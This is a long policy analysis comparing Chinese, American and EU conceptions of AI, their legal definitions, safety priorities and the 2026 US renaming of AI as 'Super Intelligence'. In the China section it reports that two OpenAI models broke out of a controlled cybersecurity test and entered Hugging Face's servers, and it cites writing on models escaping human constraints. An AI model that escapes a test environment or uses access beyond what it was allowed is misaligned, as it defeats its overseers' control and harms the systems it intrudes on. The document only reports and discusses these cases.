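# How Chinese, American and European conceptions of AI shape safety priorities and international talks

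## What it means for a government to have a conception of AI

A government's conception of artificial intelligence (AI) is its working idea of what AI is. It shows in the definitions officials write into law, the aims they attach to the technology and the dangers they name. China, the United States and the European Union (EU) have different conceptions, which may be one reason they can sign the same text about "AI safety" and then fear and regulate different things.

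China, the United States and the EU all joined the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain, in November 2023. EU legislators were then finishing the AI Act, a law that sorts AI products by the harm they could do. China's internet regulator had just brought in rules for chatbots and image generators, which dealt mostly with the content these tools produce. President Biden had signed an executive order that week requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

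*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from 2023 to 2025 and argues that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as social infrastructure. The paper argues that the usual explanations for this kind of mismatch, rivalry and clumsy institutions, are not enough. If this is right, more trust between Washington and Beijing would not be sufficient for an agreement, because negotiators would still have to settle what the agreement was about. The paper may overstate its case. Its American texts include Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, and governments that distrust each other could easily write incompatible rules even if they agreed on what AI is.

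### Models, systems and the most capable AI

"AI model" and "AI system" mean different things in law, though people often use them interchangeably. *What is AI?* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, defines a model as the core component that draws inferences from inputs to produce outputs. An AI system is the complete tool, which may combine several models. ChatGPT is a system, and the trained network inside it is a model. A hospital's triage tool and a homework helper can run on the same model, so an inspector enforcing a rule about systems would go to the hospital, while one enforcing a rule about models would go to the company that trained the model.

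EU legislators wrote rules for both. Article 3 of the EU AI Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column Froman wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank he heads, uses a stricter one. It requires that the system surpass human cognitive power and also improve itself. Froman then asks how anyone will know when AGI has arrived, since the moment might not be obvious. There is no agreed test, which makes AGI awkward to write into law. Legislators who want to cover the most capable models have instead relied on stand-ins, such as the amount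 of computation used in training.

Frontier risks are the severe dangers that come with the most capable AI models at any given time, so the set of models in question keeps changing. The standard examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and one that escapes human control. The nearest EU term, "systemic risk", also applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, but it covers a wider range of harms, including damage to public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

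*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites public statements, collected by Wasil and Durgin, in which leaders in both China and the United States worry about AGI and loss of control. It also cites a review of more than 40 policy documents by Siddiqui and colleagues, which found that American labs defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese labs acknowledged the practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. The review's finding is now at least a year old, but it is more informative than the statements, which are easy to make, because it concerns what organisations do.

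### Three framings

A framing is the purpose, promise or threat that a government attributes to AI. Three framings account for most of what the three governments write about AI.

In the application framing, AI is a general-purpose tool whose value lies in its use in industry, services and administration. For example, China's industry ministry estimated that over 60% of the country's large manufacturers would have adopted some form of "AI + Manufacturing" by the end of 2025. This figure measures success by adoption, regardless of who owns the most capable model.

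In the general-intelligence framing, AI is a path to systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and whoever builds them first gains an advantage. Froman finds this framing in the American habit of describing competition with China as a race toward AGI, and he connects the race to US limits on the sale of advanced chips.

In the risk-object framing, AI is something that can cause harm, so officials must classify, test and supervise it. The AI Act's list of definitions begins with "AI system" and "risk", and later includes "importer", "recall" and "CE marking", which are terms from European product law.

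No government keeps to one framing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), a fact sheet on a programme for AI in science, refers to "global AI dominance" and, in the same list, to orders on AI education and on exporting American AI technology, which are about application. Chinese companies and agencies work on large language models too. The European Commission has its own strategy for getting businesses to adopt AI. Governments differ in which framing they put first when framings conflict, and that is harder to tell from a document than whether it contains a phrase.

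### One definition, several framings

A legal definition of AI sets what a text covers. Two governments can share a definition and still frame AI in completely different ways.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD defined "AI system" because it found "AI" by itself too vague to act on. The 2019 definition described a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives defined by humans. On 8 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the OECD Council revised the wording. Objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", and the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The Council also added "content" to the list of outputs, so the definition now clearly covers text and image generators. The change to "objectives" reflects how developers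 build models today. The OECD explains that when a model learns from data, the engineer may not know which objectives the data carry.

American and European law both draw on this sentence, but they use different versions of it. Congress adapted the 2019 wording in a 2020 statute, and the U.S. Code (2024) still contains the phrase "a given set of human-defined objectives". EU legislators deliberately adopted the 2023 wording almost whole. The stated aim in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, is a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. The recital also excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people.

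An American and a European lawyer would therefore agree that a given chatbot is AI, but the definition serves different purposes in their laws. In the U.S. Code, it introduces a chapter on an advisory committee, research and education, and a research programme at the Department of Energy. In the AI Act, it precedes a list of prohibitions and duties, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call it "decisive" for the reach of the law. The OECD expected such differences and explained that its definition leaves each jurisdiction free to make its own regulatory choices.

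A single government can also change how it frames AI without changing its definition. Aspen Digital, a policy group that published a handbook of legal definitions of AI, notes that many executive orders under both Biden and Trump use the definition from the 2020 statute, though Biden's best-known order was about safety testing and Trump's first was about dominance. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that when Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, he defined the new term by pointing to the same section of the U.S. Code.

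China is less closely tied to the OECD text. It is not an OECD member, though it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI define only the technology they regulate, namely models and related techniques that can generate text, images, audio, video and similar content.

The definition of AI is often the least revealing definition in a law. Aspen Digital notes that drafters tend to pair it with companion terms, such as "high-risk system" or "deployer", which often determine who has to do what. These terms reveal more about what a government fears than the definition of AI does.

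### How much a document weighs

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. Governments that adhere to it should try to carry it out, but courts will not enforce it.

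| Document | Force | What it is good evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU regulation | Law in every member state | What companies must do |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding | How the Commission reads the law |
| US statute | Law until Congress changes it | What a majority in Congress could agree on |
| US executive order | Directs federal agencies; a later president can revoke it | The current president's priorities |
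| Chinese Communist Party decision | Not legislation, but officials at every level must follow it | Political direction for years ahead |
| State Council opinion (China) | Directs ministries and provinces; puts no direct legal duty on companies | What the central government wants done |
| Ministry measure (China) | Binding rule, with penalties | What companies must do |
| Technical standard (China) | Mandatory or voluntary, depending on its type | How officials check compliance |
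| Speech or summit readout | None | What a leader wanted an audience to hear |

In the EU and the United States, documents with more legal force also tend to matter more politically. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, published by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection associations, describes the EU hierarchy, in which the Act is binding, the Commission's guidelines help people apply it, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. In the United States, an executive order can get agencies to act within days, but it cannot amend a statute.

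China differs in that its most politically authoritative documents, Party decisions, impose no legal duties on companies, a point foreign readers often misunderstand. The rules that bind companies come from much lower in the hierarchy, usually from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) acting with other agencies. Technical standards rank lower still, but even a nominally voluntary standard can determine whether the regulator accepts a chatbot for registration. Party decisions are therefore more useful for judging where policy is going, and ministry measures for finding out what a developer has to do this year.

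Speeches deserve the least weight. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

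Mixing these types can mislead. The familiar contrast, in which Europe regulates, America races and China applies, comes partly from comparing a European law with an American slogan and a Chinese industrial plan. The contrast is less clear when comparing only laws, because China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

### From conception to negotiating position

A government's conception of AI matters for safety only if it affects what the government does. One can check this in four steps: what the government takes AI to be, which dangers it lists as a result, what its rules require and when, and what its diplomats ask for abroad. The third step has two parts, a regulatory trigger and a test. The trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply, such as the computing power used in training or the offer of a service to the public. The test is what the developer then has to show or hand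 over.

American policy in 2026 is a fairly clear example. In the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump presents AI as a field in which the country leads because it refuses to over-regulate. He warns that advanced capabilities bring "new national security considerations". The government asks for a month's access to an advanced model before its release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

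Each step fits the one before. The steps would also fit if conceptions had no influence, because a country that believes it is ahead has an obvious interest in refusing limits, whatever it thinks AI is. The Chinese case fits less well. Xi Jinping used the same meeting to call for keeping AI under human control, but China's 2023 measures apply when a service is offered to the public, and much of their test concerns content. Beijing's idea of AI may be broader than those rules, or the speech may have been meant for a foreign audience. Cases like this, where the steps don't match, are the useful ones for distinguishing the influence of a conception from that of an interest.

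"Washington thinks" and "Beijing wants" are also simplifications, because politicians and institutions in each place have different aims. Giella reports that in the first week of December 2026, while the president was celebrating superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models. In China, the internet regulator worries about what chatbots tell people, while the industry ministry wants factories to use more AI. The European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states had different aims when they negotiated the AI Act.

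Company statements can also be mistaken for government views, because they are more vivid than official ones. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, describes AGI as its goal. These statements are evidence about the companies and do not show that the US government or China's State Council shares their views.

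## China: AI as a technology to be applied across the economy

Four texts set out most of China's national AI policy: a State Council plan from 2017, the readout of a Politburo session in April 2025, the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, and the AI passages of the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The texts present AI mainly as a tool for factories, hospitals and government offices. This emphasis has grown since the 2017 plan, which reads more like a plan for competing in a technological race.

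### What the main texts call AI

In *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council called AI 引领未来的战略性技术, "a strategic technology that leads the future", and a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to build a 先发优势, or first-mover advantage. According to China Justice Observer (2017), a website on Chinese law, the plan's three goals were for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. None of the three goals sets a target for how many people or firms use AI.

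The change of emphasis was clear by 25 April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI. It was the first on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). As is usual at these sessions, an expert, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture and the general secretary, Xi Jinping, then gave instructions. Xi told officials to 突出应用导向, which CSET translates as "be strongly oriented toward applications" and the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), translates as "prioritize practical application".

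Xi also called for China to do its own research. The headline of Xinhua's Chinese readout, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025), puts 自立自强, "self-reliance and self-strengthening", ahead of application. Xi admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, told officials to 正视差距, "face up to the gap", and asked for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He said that China could gain the advantage in AI only through breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools.

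The AI Plus opinions followed in August 2025. Their name echoes "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for putting ordinary industries online. The State Council (2025) aimed for the "broad and deep integration" (广泛深度融合) of AI with every part of the economy and society, and named six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wanted the use rate (普及率) of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "smart economy and smart society".

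The State Council's 90% target for 2030 concerns the use of devices and software agents, though *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. A country could reach the target largely through phones with built-in assistants, with very little change in its factories. Local governments have nonetheless adopted the number unchanged. In its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city of Chongqing promises a use rate above 90% by 2030, along with a core "smart economy" industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

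Ministries have written their own follow-ups. The one for manufacturing includes a promise to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to learn from (CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*). In August 2026 officials from the industry ministry reported on progress, and Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*, sum up the aim for the next five years as a move from 技术突破, "technical breakthroughs", to 价值创造, "value creation". They report that more than 30% of manufacturers above the official size threshold now have some AI coverage, about half the share the ministry had expected for the end of 2025. The two figures may measure different things, since adopting "some form" of AI is a low bar, but the gap is a good reason to be wary of Chinese adoption rates in general.

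According to VandeHei, the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a full chapter to computing power. Its central instruction is to "deepen and expand AI Plus" (深化拓展“人工智能+”). The planners justify this by pointing to China's plentiful data, complete range of industries, and many places to try things out. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the government work report presented alongside the draft plan also called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors.

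### Why the application framing suits the state

The most obvious attraction is productivity. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, VandeHei notes, and the country has nearly as many people over 60 as the entire population of the United States. Machines that do the work of missing workers would help, but they would do less for youth unemployment, which VandeHei puts at 19%. This may be why the State Council listed new jobs among the goals of AI Plus.

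Another reason is doctrinal. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of expert essays in a Party theory journal, Yang Jianlei argues that AI is a new kind of 生产工具, or "production tool". Such tools matter greatly to Marxists because historical materialism measures a society's development by them. Yang therefore rejects the idea that AI is "digital life" and argues that treating it as a 类主体, a quasi-subject with a mind of its own, could lead to bad strategy. On this view, people fear that machines will replace humanity because they don't understand the technology. The journal had invited Yang as one of three outside experts, so the essay is better evidence of what Party editors find acceptable than of what the government has decided.

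Yang acknowledges that China still depends on foreigners for high-end training chips, that foreign companies still lead the main deep-learning software frameworks, and that Chinese researchers have been better at following than at inventing. Yang argues that China should let the needs of its factories guide the technology's development. In Yang's view, millions of manufacturers face hard practical problems, and solving them will improve Chinese algorithms, chips and software together, without the ever-greater use of computing power and electricity that Yang calls the Western "aesthetics of violence" (暴力美学).

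The argument for applying AI across the economy is convenient for a country that cannot buy enough of the best chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced processors in one place, whereas a hospital or a mine can often get by with a smaller, already trained model. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, points out that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors. Under those restrictions, the Chinese government would be unwise to promise that it will win a race that depends on having the most computing power.

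Internet Plus was already pushing a general technology into every trade seven years before the main American chip controls of October 2022, so the controls can't fully explain China's focus on applying AI. They probably strengthened an existing habit among Chinese planners. It is also unclear how far this focus reduces the need for chips. Running AI in every factory and phone also takes a great deal of computing, and a self-reliant chip supply requires expensive basic research that pays off slowly. Wide adoption does, however, provide customers for Chinese chipmakers whose products are not yet the best.

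Foreign observers disagree about how sensible China's approach is. The editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States with a more pragmatic Chinese leadership. But it also calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic" and suggests that China may have its own AI bubble. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds "a lot of hype" in Beijing's plans and warns that embracing AI does not guarantee success. A focus on applying AI can be as unrealistic as a race to AGI if officials expect the technology to fix problems such as weak domestic demand.

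### Development and security

Chinese leaders rarely mention AI's benefits without its dangers. The usual formula is 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and security", where *anquan*, the word for "security", also means "safety". Xi used it in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also called AI a new engine of world economic growth and said it should be a 可信工具, a "trusted tool", for humanity. He compared it to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said it must run both fast and steadily.

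Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), published on the website of the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, explained the image by saying that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is a gamble. It argues that regulation helps adoption because clear rules make companies and the public more confident about using AI. This is a reasonable theory of regulation, and many people in Brussels would agree with it. But it gives little guidance for cases where speed and steadiness conflict, such as when a model is both very useful and possibly uncontrollable.

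Later that month the same website published an article on such a case, Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a controlled cybersecurity test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treats this as evidence that loss of control is a real risk and discusses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. But Zhong concludes that countries must by no means refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up governance as they do so. Zhong blames the accident partly on American policy, which Zhong thinks leaves too much to the market, and also finds European regulation too strict for innovation.

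The same pairing is in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit. It is China's closest counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

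CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Several of its members study AI risks and also build models or help the government promote the industry. Britain's institute, by contrast, is a government body that tests models built by others. The Chinese arrangement gives safety researchers good access to developers and officials but makes them somewhat less independent. It also lets China take part in international meetings on safety without creating a new regulator at home.

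### Is China pursuing AGI?

There is a fair amount of evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI, although the usual contrast between an America racing to AGI and a China focused on using AI in factories implies that it isn't.

The 15th Five-Year Plan itself calls for innovation in areas such as AI agents and robots, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence". (Translators disagree about whether the Chinese term means AGI in the American sense.) Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though the Politburo had already used the term in April 2023, when the readout of a meeting on the economy told officials to attach importance to AGI's development. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum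 LessWrong, takes the new wording as a declaration of intent but also complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. "Explore paths" is weak language by the standards of Chinese planning, which uses many percentages and dates for the government's high priorities.

City governments have gone further. In 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote AGI, covering computing power, training data and research. The city also hosts the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 and whose declared purpose is AGI. Local programmes matter in China because cities pay for a large share of industrial policy. But cities also copy fashionable terms from one another, so a programme with "general AI" in its title may mostly subsidise ordinary language models.

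CSET has followed this research for years. *China's Advanced AI Research* looks at Chinese work on next-generation AI, meaning systems with much broader uses than the narrow ones common when the paper came out. It neither rules out AGI as a result of this work nor treats it as especially likely, and it suggests that advances may take forms that a layperson would not recognise as intelligence. People often quote CSET's work as proof that China wants AGI, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Official plans still show an interest in unusual approaches to AI. At their August 2026 press conference, industry ministry officials listed brain-inspired computing and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment behaves, among the frontier technologies they would support.

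CSET researchers have also argued that adoption can itself be a route to AGI, using Wuhan as their main example. The idea there is that AI embedded in a city's factories, shops and public services will learn from real surroundings and become more general. If the researchers are right, the distinction between applying AI and pursuing AGI is less sharp. Yang makes a milder version of this argument, describing a cycle in which AI gets smarter the more people use it. Neither argument shows that the cycle would lead as far as AGI, since data from a steelworks, for example, may only produce a model that is very good at steelmaking.

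DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The post also gives the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception. These firms need official goodwill, and Beijing has let them state such aims in public, but that does not amount to a national programme to pursue them.

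Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describe China as running several AI races at once. The state of the industry is consistent with that. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about half a year, according to VandeHei, but Chinese firms make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, and more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. China is pursuing both adoption and capability, but this does not show which race the government would prioritize if it had to choose.

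The central documents still favour adoption. The State Council's AI Plus policy sets numerical targets for the use of AI, while the Five-Year Plan sets no comparable date for AGI. In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, described its policy for the next five years as 以落地应用牵引技术创新, "using practical applications to pull technological innovation". CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reports that the commission's priorities are jobs that are dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. The commission also plans to keep building national pilot bases, where firms in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care can get shared computing power, models and data.

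China's AI spending is harder to interpret. VandeHei writes that China has reached its present position with a fraction of American investment. One would expect a state set on reaching AGI first above all else to spend more, but the low figure could also just reflect a shortage of chips to buy. Much of the public spending would support either the pursuit of AGI or the use of AI across the economy. For example, the 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity that Zhao and Zhou report can run factory software or train a large model (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).

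Chinese companies and some local governments appear to be pursuing AGI with the central government's approval and some of its support, but the central government does not appear to have organised national policy around reaching AGI first. That could change quickly, and there may be secret programmes that public documents would not reveal.

### What Beijing said about AGI and superintelligence in late 2026

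Xi calls AI a tool, but he allows that it might stop behaving like one. Although he did not mention AGI or superintelligence in his July speech, he asked how people should live with machines once machines "begin to think", and he said that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. In September, the foreign ministry responded to Trump's term "super intelligence" by saying that it respects the term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Neither phrase commits Beijing to a goal.

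The strongest statement came in *Qiushi* on 16 November, when Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Others see it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

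The article seems to conflict with Yang's essay from five months earlier, in which he described the idea of a machine with its own purposes as a popular misunderstanding. It also weakens VandeHei's September claim that China does not get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI", because at least one author with access to the Party's main theory journal is worried about it, or thinks it useful to appear worried.

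Qing Yuan wants red lines that no one may cross, and in the same passage wants room for industry to experiment and to "fully release" AI's value to the real economy. Nowhere in the article does Qing Yuan call for China to slow down or stop building more capable models. For international cooperation, Qing Yuan recommends starting with applications in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

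## The United States: from managed risk to a race for superintelligence

China's emphasis on applying AI grew over several years, but the American conception changed faster because Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's AI policy on his first day. The legal definition of AI stayed the same, even after Trump renamed the technology "Super Intelligence" in September 2026.

### The definition Congress wrote

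The U.S. legal definition of AI, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It opens with the OECD's 2019 idea of a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It then describes how such a system perceives an environment through inputs from machines and people, automatically turns these perceptions into models, and uses the models to work out options.

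The definition doesn't depend on how capable a system is, so a bank's credit-scoring program and OpenAI's best model can both meet it. Congress had little reason to separate the two in a law about research and education.

### Managing risk, 2023 and 2024

The 2020 act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to write a voluntary guide to AI risk. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that wants to screen job applicants with AI, for example, would make someone responsible for the tool, work out whom it could harm, test how often it wrongly rejects people from different groups, and then decide whether to fix, restrict or drop it. The framework deals with harm to people, organisations and the environment,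 and contains almost nothing about competition with other countries.

Nine months later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order says AI has "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It warns that irresponsible use could worsen harms such as fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and could also eliminate jobs, weaken competition and create risks to national security. The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure", which the order says requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

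The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry out those evaluations. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Biden also considered competition. The summary of his 2023 executive order in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, begins with measures to improve American innovation, competition and leadership. That entry is titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. His administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. Officials in Washington were already thinking about a race in 2023, but the order, the president's main document on AI, put safety first.

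### Dominance as the aim

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and required his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days.

AGORA classifies Biden's order as applying mainly to the government. Its repeal therefore took tasks away from agencies more than it freed companies from rules, although the largest developers no longer had to report their safety tests. Trump described the repeal more dramatically in a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

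In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, seeking voluntary agreements with developers and looking for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The department also gave it tasks related to international competition, such as assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. That September the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security.

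The centre's tasks did not include bias or disinformation, which Biden had named among his main worries. The work therefore partly changed when AISI became CAISI, which makes this renaming a useful comparison for the larger one in 2026.

The action plan followed on 23 July 2025. According to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), its stated goal is to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations" that hold the country back. The plan also recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation,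 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up data centre construction, including on federal land, which the White House presented as part of "bold, large-scale industrial plans".

Some of the plan could have appeared in a Biden administration document. For example, it recommends research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

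Trump repeated the language of a race in later orders. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on AI for science, he described America as "in a race for global technology dominance". In the December 2025 order, which aimed to replace state AI laws with a single national framework, he promised "dominance across many domains". These phrases describe a contest for leadership in a technology and an industry. They don't include the claim, which many people in Silicon Valley believe, that whoever builds a superhuman machine will win.

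By June 2026 some of the concern about dangerous models had returned, this time as a security matter. Trump's order that month (Federal Register, 2026) combines "global AI dominance" with a promise to protect government and private computer systems. It also created the voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA's role suggests that the administration sees some danger in these models.

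### From "artificial" to "super"

Trump's campaign to rename AI began with his dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix recalls that at the launch of the action plan, Trump said he couldn't stand the name and called the technology "pure genius". In December 2025 he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with options that included "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence.

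By then AI had become a political problem for Trump. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) describes protests over data centres, fears about jobs, and warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI that they did not fully understand the systems they were building. His advisers had told him that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November midterm elections.

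Trump announced the new name at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He said that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", that American documents would now call it "super intelligence", and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he regards as a hoax. He promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", though he also said that "we have to be careful".

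The State Department acted within hours. Michael Drager, a senior official in the bureau that runs American missions to UN agencies, emailed employees to "change all references" in their documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The next day American representatives used "SI" at a Security Council meeting on AI. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026), a cable in October extended the rule to the whole department. It covered emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but exempted legal language and historical records.

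### The order of 29 September

A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is number 14434, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump signed it a few hours after a White House lunch where nearly two dozen technology leaders had come to discuss the risks of AI.

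Trump writes in the order that American technologies now "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared, in the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He says the government's vocabulary should reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities". He therefore tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term where the rule applies. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

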